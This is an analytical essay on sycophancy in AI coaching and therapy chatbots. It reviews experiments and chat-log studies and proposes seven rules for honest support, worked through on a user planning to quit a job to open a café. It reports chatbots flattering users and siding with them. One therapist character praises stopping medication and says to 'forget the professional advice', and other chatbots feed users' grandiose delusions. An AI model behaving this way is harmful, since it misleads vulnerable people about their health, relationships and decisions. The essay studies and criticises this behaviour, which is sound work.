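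All five characters flattered the user at some point. Two urged the user to involve a doctor but later gave them plans for coming off the medication. At message 48, when the user wondered about stopping, one therapist character asked about side effects and whether the user had told their doctor. About 16 messages later, when the user said they were going to stop, it replied, "I admire the bravery and strength behind that choice." Later it told them to "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

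Hengesbach and Winters conclude that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, and OpenAI has said the same of its own. But the decline wasn't steady. The same therapist praised the user's bravery, then shortly afterward warned about withdrawal symptoms when the user asked whether stopping was a good idea. It may have responded differently partly because the user asked a question instead of announcing a decision. That matters for coaching because the café user announces a plan without asking whether to resign.

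The test can't measure how often this happens, because one researcher ran one scenario once with each character. No therapist received the same messages, and the authors, who want stricter regulation, chose which excerpts to print. Still, one such conversation shows that it can happen, and a test that ended at message 48 would have missed it. A stronger test would repeat each conversation several times and give some of the same messages to therapists. It would also include a user with good reason to change their medication, to check for replies that challenge a reasonable decision.

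## What validating replies do to the people who receive them

The Character.AI therapist's praise for a patient's "bravery" did no harm, because the patient was a researcher playing a role. Several experiments have tested how agreeable replies affect people who bring a chatbot a real problem. Most of these replies endorsed what the person had done or wanted to do, although researchers often call them validating.

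### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, provides the best-known evidence. The researchers first gave 11 language models three sets of messages. The first set contained general requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose writers had lost the vote. The third contained statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

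The table shows how often, on average, the models approved of what the user had done or planned, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

| Messages | Number | Models approved | Humans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Quarrels in which readers blamed the writer | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | no comparison |

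The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The 49 is in percentage points. On general advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, so they affirmed actions more than twice as often as people did. A 49 per cent increase would have brought the rate to only about 58%. The 49 seems to be the average of the 48-, 51- and 47-point gaps in the three sets.

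The 87% covers only replies that took a clear position, and most did not. The researchers left out the rest, which for a typical model were about 70% of its replies to general requests and nearly 80% of its replies about harmful actions. So the models approved nearly nine times in ten when they took a side, but in a smaller share of all their replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted in other ways. The human rate for the quarrels is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, and the 51% is best read as how often the models disagreed with Reddit users.

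### What endorsement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

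Afterwards everyone rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
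| Imagined quarrel, with a human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for such a short conversation, though they are smaller when the conflict is real. People know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read, so a chatbot's opinion probably counts for less. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The researchers measured what people intended or wrote during the study, but did not check whether anyone later reconciled.

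The endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's perspective. This may partly explain their effect on users. In the café case, such a reply would focus on the user's courage and barely mention what might be worrying their partner.

The live chat, however, compared two extremes. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People rated their own rightness at roughly 5.2 on average after talking to the endorsing chatbot, and roughly 4.2 after talking to the other. If the average would have been 4.2 without any chat, endorsement produced the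 whole difference. If it would have been 5.2, endorsement had no effect, and the disapproving chatbot made people less confident that they were right. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities or rule out anything in between.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. This is plausible, and it suggests that a coach may not avoid flattery by staying vague.

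The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chat, and no one established who was in the wrong. Some people may not have owed the apology that the disapproving chatbot nudged them towards. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict sways people, but weaker evidence that endorsement worsened their judgement.

### Tone, labels and trust

One of the experiments with imagined quarrels also varied the tone of the reply. Some participants read a reply in the warm, informal style of a close friend, and others read the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It didn't change the effect of endorsement either.

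A friendly reply that told people they were in the wrong had about the same effect on them as a cold one, so an honest coach doesn't need to sound stern. The result also means that making a flattering coach less friendly won't protect its users. The test covered only a single written reply, and tone might matter more over months.

In the other experiment with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but endorsement influenced both groups about equally. Telling people they are talking to an AI therefore seems unlikely to make them more careful with its praise.

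Participants consistently rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones, trusted their source somewhat more and were 13% more willing to return to it. These differences are modest, but an A/B test would still favour the endorsing version.

Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, reports that people were equally likely to judge the endorsing AI and the disapproving AI objective. The endorsing replies rarely told users they were "right" and more often made the case for them in neutral, academic-sounding language. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected by its endorsement. A measured reply that sides with the user may therefore be more dangerous than gushing praise.

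### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Cheng and Lee also worked on the May 2026 studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, which included the missing neutral version. In one test, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the agreeing chatbot or the impartial one. The agreeing chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The Science paper measured something slightly different, since someone can feel less like apologising to a friend without blaming them more. But the result suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have produced a good part of the gap in the live chat.

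These studies were mainly about how an agreeable chatbot changes people's experience of human company. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information equally from both. The agreeable chatbot was better than the impartial one at recognizing people's strengths and giving emotional support, but not at giving information.

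Next, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, discussed their problem with one of the two chatbots and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the agreeing chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood than those who used the other one (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). If the café user felt that way, they might never talk to their partner about it.

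In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the agreeing, impartial or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics the researchers chose because the user might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the agreeing chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the impartial one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Their preference for asking friends and family for advice instead of the AI was also 0.37 points smaller, though they spent no less time with other people.

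A drop of 0.19 points is too small for most individuals to notice. The researchers argue that small effects add up when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is fair if the effect lasts, but three weeks is too short to know whether it would grow, level off or fade. They had also planned to treat social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes the finding more tentative than the paper's title suggests. The evidence about effort covers what people expected after a single chat, and no one measured how hard their conversations with friends actually were.

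The impartial chatbot was also an unusual comparison. It wrote a draft, and a second step then deleted any validating or affirming language. This would tend to remove sympathy along with agreement, so either could explain the difference. A coach that acknowledged the café user's hurt without endorsing their account of the partner would fall somewhere between the two chatbots, but no participant talked to one like that.

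### The challenging version

Ibrahim and colleagues built the challenging chatbot by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user seemed to ask it to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. The chatbot therefore challenged every user, whether or not their reasoning was flawed.

Over the three weeks, people felt less understood by the chatbot that challenged them than by the agreeing one, and found its conversations less helpful. They also felt less good afterwards and were less inclined to follow its advice. They were less certain of their views than the agreeing chatbot's users, while users of the impartial and agreeing versions didn't differ in certainty. Given the topics, lower certainty may have been an improvement, but it doesn't prove that people made better decisions. Being challenged didn't seem to do much harm, since emotional wellbeing didn't differ among users of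 the three versions.

In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, unlabeled, for three turns each, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The agreeing chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, and these people were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the agreeing one to say that their choice had given the most objective advice. People cited useful advice as their reason about equally often, whichever chatbot they chose.

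This is evidence against the idea that people will choose the honest coach once they have tried both kinds. But more than 45% chose something other than agreement after only three turns, and the challenging version was crude. More people might choose a coach that questioned only the doubtful parts of a plan.

### How an agreeable chatbot affects choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what people chose rather than how they felt. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30 that economists commonly study. The decisions included dividing $3 with a stranger, choosing between a savings account and an investment fund, and estimating a tax bill. Many of them affected what participants earned.

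Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. This produced 10,019 usable conversations.

To measure how one-sided a chatbot was, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one choice or the other. When people decided how many paid counting exercises to do, for example, the good hourly wage was a reason to do more and the boredom was a reason to do fewer. A language model then read each conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. Human raters checked a sample and gave similar answers. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the way the person was already leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

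Unlike a count of approving replies, this measure detects one-sidedness that comes from leaving things out. A chatbot could accurately tell the café user about their savings, their enthusiasm and the regrets of people who never try, without praising them or mentioning the rent.

The researchers expected that if people took one-sided advice at face value, it would push those who leaned in opposite directions further apart. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned towards a high number and those who leaned towards a low one differed by about one standard deviation. The ordinary chatbot, though sycophantic, narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth, as the first group went a little lower and the second a little higher. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

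The more sycophantic chatbot removed nearly all of this effect. Its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who hadn't chatted at all. So the extra sycophancy took away most of the advice's benefit, but it didn't drive people to more extreme choices than they would have made alone.

Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, because some of these decisions depend on taste. But in the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

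The researchers then sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, which suggests that one-sidedness isn't limited to the older models in the Science paper. The imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024.

### Why the effects look smaller

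Ordinary sycophancy did much less damage in these tasks than the Science paper would suggest, and on average the conversations helped. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study compared. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, which shows whether using one leaves people better or worse off. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved, which shows how much difference the verdict makes and will naturally produce a larger effect.

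The ordinary chatbot was also less one-sided. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, so even a biased conversation included points that people hadn't thought of. The endorsing chatbot in the live chat was instructed to find the user's conduct justified, so it had little reason to raise opposing points.

The kind of problem matters as well. A chatbot asked about an investment decision has most of the relevant facts and can add useful ones. In a quarrel it has only the user's account, and the most useful missing fact is usually the other person's side. Finding out that you have treated a friend badly is also more painful than finding out that you have invested too cautiously, and a reply that spares you the pain is easier to believe. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves say that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects close to people's identity, and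 they mention conflicts between people.

Their explanation is that people expect a chatbot to be agreeable and discount what it tells them. Participants who used AI at least weekly benefited more from the ordinary chatbot, which is consistent with this explanation if experience teaches people to discount. But this is only a correlation, and the explanation fits poorly with the finding that people considered endorsing and disapproving chatbots equally objective. Perhaps people discount praise for an investment more readily than praise for their character.

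The two studies also disagree about what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but by less than 0.1 points on a 5-point scale. Both results could be right if people prefer endorsement to criticism, as in the other studies, but don't want a chatbot that agrees even more than today's do.

The café user's message contains both kinds of problem. Whether four months of savings will last is largely a factual question, and even a rather flattering coach might improve the decision by mentioning rent and equipment. The complaint that the partner is "just negative" resembles the quarrels in the Science paper. A coach could plausibly help with the budget and harm the relationship in the same reply.

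### Conversations that became delusional

All these experiments report averages over ordinary users in short, supervised conversations, so they could easily miss a rare but severe harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o. Some users came to believe that they had discovered new physics, and others that the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide.

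A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers developed by reading the logs. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one user, for instance, that what they had just described was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. Conversations tended to continue longer after such messages. Human raters agreed only moderately with the model's labels, so the percentage could be off.

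The paper also reports that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but this figure is less useful because it includes summaries of what the user has said, which counsellors trained in motivational interviewing routinely give. Telling someone that their idea has cosmic importance is much more clearly sycophantic.

These percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because people entered the sample only after something had gone wrong. Some volunteered through a survey about harm from chatbots, others came through a support group, and journalists referred a few more. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The logs of these nineteen people therefore can't show how common such cases are among all users. The 37.5% is also a share of messages, so it doesn't measure how many users ever receive such a message.

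The logs also cannot show how often grandiose praise leads to delusion, because they contain no users who received the same praise and were unaffected. Delusion may also prompt the praise, since a person who announces a breakthrough in physics invites a reply about its importance. The study shows what these conversations contain once they have gone wrong, which helps a company decide what to look for in its own logs, which include ordinary users for comparison.

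### Criticism and replies

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in Science in July 2026, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues show a causal effect but questions their comparison of AI replies with human ones. In extracts that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they flatter one another too.

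The objection is a good one, because strangers on a forum that exists to pass judgement are probably blunter than most people's friends, so the gap between chatbots and friends may be smaller than 48 points. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They defend theirs by arguing that many users expect an AI to be neutral, and add that the results held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. They leave open whether comparison with close friends would widen or narrow the gap. The criticism applies only to the comparison of models with people, since the experiments on users don't depend on how often humans flatter.

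Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the paper understates the problem. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Calacci says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Calacci also says that small changes to a Reddit post, such as different pronouns, can flip a model's verdict, and concludes that the measured rates are "a bit of a floor". The point about long conversations supports that conclusion, but the point about wording doesn't obviously support it, because a change in wording could also flip the verdict against the user.

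Conlon and Schwardmann's criticism matters most for the experiments on users. They point out that comparing a sycophantic chatbot with its opposite can't show how using AI differs from deciding without it. They were responding to the 2025 version, but the Science paper has the same limitation. The researchers who ran the experiments answer that neutral replies tend to come across as approval. That explains why they left out a neutral chatbot, but not why they didn't include a group that talked to no one, which would have avoided the difficulty.

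Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and therefore less appealing. Cheng and colleagues reply that they separated endorsement from a warm style and that warmth didn't account for the harm, which implies that a company could keep the warmth. But they agree that the role of emotional validation still needs separate study. Their warm replies were friendly in manner, but the experiment didn't vary whether a reply told people their feelings made sense. No experiment has yet tested a coach that says "it makes sense that this hurts" and then disagrees with the plan.

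## Writing rules for supportive honesty

A company that wants its AI coach to say "it makes sense that this hurts" and then disagree with the user's plan has to tell the model when to do each. "Be supportive but honest" is too vague, because two people could read the same reply and disagree about whether it followed the instruction. AI developers have published much longer documents on how their models should behave, and some passages are specific enough to borrow.

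### What developers and clinicians ask for

The most detailed of these documents is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to acknowledge what a user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" if the belief could cause distress. This is the distinction between validation and endorsement, but OpenAI wrote it for delusions and mania. It is harder to apply to the café user, who calls their partner "just negative". That isn't a delusion, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much support a belief needs before it counts as grounded. (The company revised the document in August 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.)

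The sample replies are more useful than the rule. In one, a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. The approved reply acknowledges that the user has noticed a strong link, then asks about times when the newscasters didn't mention what the user was thinking. When the user adds that this is starting to stress them and asks why the newscasters are targeting them, OpenAI rates the same reply lower because it ignores the distress. Whether a reply is good therefore depends on particular facts in the message, and usable rules have to specify those facts.

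OpenAI wants its models to be a "firm sounding board" that respectfully challenges a user's thinking. An earlier version of its guidance, from February 2025, said a model "may politely push back" when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. Neither wording is easy to test. The earlier one also allows the model to stay silent, and a reviewer would have to decide what the user's best interests are before checking a reply against them.

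Two of the samples seem to conflict. When a user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks whether to break up, OpenAI approves "Only you can decide what's right for you" and rejects a reply that tells the user to move on. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, OpenAI rejects a reply that consists only of disclaimers and approves one that says most people do better with index funds. Both judgements are sensible, since the first user gave almost no information and the second asked a question with a well-known general answer. The café user's question falls between these two because it is personal, but the part about savings can be checked. A rater who had seen only the break-up example might fail a reply that advised against resigning next week.

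OpenAI's rule on honesty comes closer to settling this. It defines lying to include both making false statements and deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". A reply that praised the café plan and deliberately left out the savings problem would break this rule. But developers can override the rule with explicit instructions, whereas nobody can override the rules on self-harm, delusions and the user's ties to other people. A company that builds a coach on OpenAI's model could therefore instruct it to withhold criticism, although some forms of deliberate deception would breach OpenAI's separate usage policies.

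The guidance on praise is weaker. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI suggests reinforcing positive behaviour with lines such as "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this". That may be true, but it applies to everyone who writes in. Another suggested line praises the user's resilience in handling the situation, but a model can rarely judge that from one message.

Anthropic trains Claude using a similar document, which it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes the company as wanting Claude to show "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness", but both the flattering and the honest café reply could pass as open-minded. Anthropic's classifier checks personal guidance for signs that are easier to recognise, such as proportionate praise, but these don't establish when a model should push back.

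In *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026) argue that challenge should be "well-timed, relational, and accountable", and that it works only with enough trust and agreement about the goals of treatment. Their framework rests on theory and their long experience as clinical psychologists, not on a systematic review or an experiment. It is also written for people who can see a client's face. "Well-timed" is good advice for a therapist but nearly useless as an instruction to a chatbot, because it doesn't specify what in the text should make the chatbot wait.

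Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. *SpecEval* points to significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present OpenAI's own tests for such gaps. But developers can't properly test whether a model follows a vague rule, so it makes sense to fix the wording first.

### Seven rules

A coach could work through these rules in order before it replies:

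1. Acknowledge the feeling the user has expressed, without accepting the explanation they attach to it. If they haven't expressed one, don't guess.
2. Separate what the user is in a position to know from what they have inferred, and notice what is missing. People know how much they have saved and what someone said to them. They are usually guessing when they explain why that person said it.
3. Check the plan against the user's own goal. If they haven't stated one, ask.
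4. Set the strength of the challenge by how much the user could lose, how hard the step would be to undo, and how good the evidence of a problem is.
5. Praise only something the user has done that the reply can name.
6. Give a view if the evidence supports one, then leave the decision with the user.
7. Hold that view until the user offers a new fact, argument or goal. If the view changes, say what changed it.

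The order is for working out what to say, and the reply itself doesn't have to follow it. I have tried to word each rule so that a reader could point to where a reply breaks it. The reader should be able to underline the words in the user's message that justify any praise. Any confident statement about the absent partner's motives breaks the rule on that subject.

The fourth rule needs the most judgement. The table gives a rough version, with stakes and reversibility combined in the rows.

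| | Little evidence of a problem | Good evidence of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Little to lose, easy to undo | Support the plan | Mention the problem once |
| Much to lose, hard to undo | Ask for the missing fact before the user acts | Advise against the step and give the reason |

Some steps are high-stakes but reversible, or low-stakes but permanent, and a designer will have to decide which row they belong in. I would usually put them in the lower row if the user is about to act, because one extra question takes little time.

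Evidence of a problem means evidence about this person's situation. Cross and colleagues give the example of someone with post-traumatic stress disorder who lives in a high-crime neighbourhood. A therapist might normally encourage such a patient to go out at night and see that nothing bad happens, but here the fear may be accurate. A coach that treats every hesitation as a limiting belief would make the same mistake of dismissing a fear that may be justified.

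Strength is also different from bluntness. When a user bristles at advice, the coach can soften the wording and ask what they have already worked out, but if the step is next week and hard to undo, the reply still has to include the warning. Here I would depart from the clinicians' advice to build trust first, because a therapist can often wait until the fourth session, while the café user may have resigned by then. The rules don't include asking permission to raise a concern, because there is little evidence that it helps and a user who said no would miss the warning.

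Nobody has tested these seven rules as a set, and the table is mostly common sense. There is fairly good evidence that telling people their feelings are wrong upsets them, and that feedback works better when it is about the task.

### The café case, rule by rule

The café user expresses frustration with their partner, and the reply can acknowledge that. The user can know their savings, their intended date and that their partner has doubts, but "just negative" is an inference. The user doesn't say what the café would cost, whether there is a lease, whether they have ever run a café or what the partner said. They may still have a budget, so the coach should say that it hasn't heard a figure, not that there isn't one.

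The user hasn't stated a goal either. If they mainly want to leave their job, a different job might be enough, and four months could be long enough to find one. If they want a café that lasts, when they resign matters much less than the budget. Asking which they want would help, because the answer would change the advice.

The coach should challenge some parts of the plan more strongly than others. It should advise against resigning next week, because the employer may not take the user back and the user's own figure is good evidence that money could run short. Opening a café could also cost a great deal, but there is almost no evidence yet about whether this one would work, so the coach should ask for the missing facts and not judge the idea. It should also ask for the facts behind the partner's doubts and not judge them.

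The one thing the user has demonstrably done is save. As for bravery, they asked a direct question and ought to get an answer, but the answer shouldn't double as approval of the plan. A reply that follows all this might be:

> "It's frustrating to be ready to go when your partner has doubts. Giving up a salary for this is probably brave, but you could still run out of money. I wouldn't resign next week. Your four months of savings would have to last until the café could pay you, and I don't know yet what it would cost to open. You've shown you can save towards something, and now the café needs a budget. I can't tell whether your partner is being negative or has spotted a problem, because I don't know what they said. When you give notice is up to you. Which matters more to you, leaving this job or having a café that's still open in a year?"

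The last rule applies to the user's next message. Suppose the user answers, "Everyone who ever did anything worthwhile was told to wait." The user has expressed a feeling and offered a slogan, but has given no new information about the money. The coach can agree that hearing "wait" again is tiresome, but its advice should stay the same. It needn't repeat the whole argument, which could become nagging. If the user instead says that their employer will keep the job open for six months, the step is much easier to undo, and the coach should say, "That changes my answer, because you could go back."

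Now change one fact and give the user two years of living costs. They still haven't mentioned a budget or what the partner said.

> "It's frustrating to be ready to go when your partner has doubts. Giving up a salary for this probably is brave, and with two years of living costs saved, you'd have time to find out whether the café works. Nothing you've told me is a reason to put off resigning, unless the money to open the café has to come out of those savings. Does it? I don't know what worries your partner, but it could be that. It's up to you when to give notice."

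The coach now asks one question instead of advising against resigning. The resignation itself is still hard to undo, but someone with enough money for two years has time to find another job if they regret it. The coach still doesn't take sides about the partner, because having more money doesn't show whether the partner is being fair. Urging this user to wait as firmly as it urged the other one would be an unwarranted challenge. The coach shouldn't challenge a user who also had a costed plan and had already answered the partner's worries.

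### Cases that strain the rules

The café case suits these rules, since there is a plan, a date and a number. Other conversations have none of these.

A user whose father has just died writes, "I should have made him see a doctor sooner." The user has no decision to make, and the table has no row for this message. Replying "There was nothing you could have done" would be kind, but the coach doesn't know that it's true, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid unrealistic reassurance. The coach could say, "It must be painful to keep going back over that. I can't know whether an earlier appointment would have changed anything. Would you like to tell me about him?" Cross and colleagues say that perhaps the deepest human part of therapy is the ability to stay with someone's suffering without rushing to fix or explain it. A chatbot can't do that in their sense, but it can avoid rushing. If the user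 later says they are selling the family house this month, they are making a decision, and the ordinary rules apply again.

Some users say they want no advice, only someone to listen. Taking them at their word is usually right, and it is consistent with these rules because a coach can reflect what a person feels without endorsing their accusations. If a user is angry at their boss, it can say "that sounds humiliating" without adding "he humiliated you on purpose". I would make an exception if the user mentions in passing that they are sending a furious resignation letter tonight. The coach should address that in a sentence, because asking only to be heard isn't asking to be left uninformed. When a message doesn't make clear what the user wants, the coach can ask. OpenAI's sample reply to a lonely user ends by asking, "What would help you most right now?"

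The second rule could do real damage when a user reports abuse. Suppose a user writes that their partner controls the money, reads their messages and frightens them. The coach has only one side of the story, as it does with the café user. But if it responded with the same careful neutrality, it would sound as though it didn't believe the user. Asking what the partner is worried about, a good question in the café case, might lead the user to discuss it with someone dangerous.

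The difference comes from how much harm each mistake can do. Taking a false report seriously and asking whether the user is safe does little harm, but if the coach doubts a true report, the user may not tell anyone again. So for safety purposes, the coach should treat the report as true and say something like, "Being frightened of your partner is serious. Are you safe to talk right now?" It can call the behaviour controlling, since that describes what the user reported, and suggest a domestic abuse service that can help them plan. It should not press them to leave tonight, because leaving without preparation can be dangerous. The coach can do all this without diagnosing the partner or advising the user on how to punish them. It should be equally alert to the reverse case, in which the user is reading their partner's messages and wants to hear that they had no choice.

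Some users say, "Don't be nice. Tear this apart." OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats a request for a roast as generally overriding the company's default against abusive language, and adults can reasonably choose their own tone. The request should change the coach's wording but not its judgement. The coach can tell the café user, "Four months isn't enough. You've given me no budget. Don't resign next week." It still has no grounds for saying that the user only wants to escape their job.

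Harsh criticism can also be sycophantic. A user who asks for it will be pleased to get it, so a model trained on approval may invent faults in a sound plan. The right answer to a well-prepared user is sometimes "I looked for a serious problem and couldn't find one." If someone asks the coach to call them pathetic, there is no plan to criticise, and the coach should ask what has happened.

### The objection from autonomy

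An obvious objection to rules like these is that an adult who wants an affirming chatbot has chosen one, and a company that supplies an honest one instead has decided that it knows better. In *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Caddy (2026) found people who love the constant praise that the writer had thought merely annoying. Affirmation may be a harmless pleasure for them, and it may matter much more to people with nobody else to talk to.

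For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Many of the people who welcomed ChatGPT's agreeable manner were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or lacked support from others. They reported that it had helped them recognise abuse, manage a crisis or stop attacking themselves, and some credited it with saving their lives. In a rough keyword count, positive feelings about such behaviour appeared in about 10% of the discussion and serious concerns in about 9.5%.

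In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some felt a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. The researchers call chatbots "vital (albeit imperfect)" resources for this community. It would be glib to tell someone whose family has rejected them that they should get their validation from real people.

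This objection is serious, but much of what these users describe isn't endorsement. In one post that Noshin and colleagues paraphrase, a mental health practitioner praises GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. That response acknowledges a hard experience and names something the person did, and the rules allow both. People who value being believed, or hearing that their reaction makes sense, would lose only confident verdicts on plans and on other people. Noshin and colleagues propose "context-aware sycophancy" for vulnerable users, but context-aware validation would give most of them what they describe, without the risk.

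People in distress do not all want agreement either. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Participants rated the importance of seven qualities on a 5-point scale. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations averaged 4.46, respectful pushback 4.21 and emotional warmth 3.99, the lowest of the seven. Nearly three-quarters had experienced sycophancy, and they rejected it more firmly than any other behaviour the survey listed. In Hobbs's survey, LGBTQ+ participants used chatbots for advice less than the others did, and worries about sycophancy were among their reasons, though the comparison group had only 13 people.

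These figures aren't conclusive. What people say they value can differ from what they pick, and when 500 people tried three chatbots in an earlier experiment, a small majority picked the one that agreed with them. A rating of 3.99 also doesn't show that people rejected warmth. And 71% of Varadarajan's participants were in therapy or on psychiatric medication, so their responses can't be assumed to apply to people who have no support.

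I think a better reply to the objection is that users have freely chosen encouragement only if they know that is what they are getting. Someone who asks for a pep talk knows this, but someone who asks "Is my plan good?" and hears "yes" from a coach that would have said yes to anything thinks they have received an assessment. Such agreement didn't serve the autonomy of one person in the Reddit study, who had been convinced that their project would succeed, then realised that ChatGPT had been flattering them. They lost all motivation and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real.

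An affirming chatbot is more valuable to a user who has no one else to talk to, but nobody else will notice if the chatbot is wrong. A foolish endorsement is less risky for a user with three close friends, since one of them will probably object.

The objection should still change the design. A user should be able to ask for less challenge, request encouragement before a job interview, or declare a subject closed, and the coach should comply without a lecture. They shouldn't be able to switch off the rule against claiming things the coach has no grounds for, or the single warning before a high-stakes step that is hard to undo. Some people will find even that paternalistic. I would concede that the warning is, but keep it because the user can ignore it.

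Companies should also be careful about telling lonely users to talk to a friend. In Varadarajan's survey, 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, but 62% had turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, which suggests that many had someone and were protecting them. Asking those users "Who would want to know about this?" may help them confide in that person. If a user has no one, the coach would do better to help them find a group or a service than to assume they have a friend.

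### When coaching should stop

The rules are written for a person who can weigh reasons and whose goal is worth serving. Suicidal thoughts, mania, delusions and eating disorders can make one or both of these conditions false, and a coach should then stop discussing goals, budgets and habits but continue the conversation. OpenAI tells its models never to change or quit a conversation about mental health, and a coach that abruptly said it couldn't discuss the subject would leave the user alone when they most need help.

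People don't always mention suicide directly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The rejected reply sympathizes about the job, then recommends a hardware store. The approved reply expresses concern for the user's safety and points them to a crisis line. It also tells the user that people care deeply about them, which OpenAI's rule requires models to convey. I would change that line, because the coach doesn't know whether it's true and a user who feels abandoned may not believe it. I would have the coach say instead that in the US, trained counsellors answer calls and texts to 988 at any hour, which is true and more useful. If the user is in immediate danger, the coach should direct them to the emergency services.

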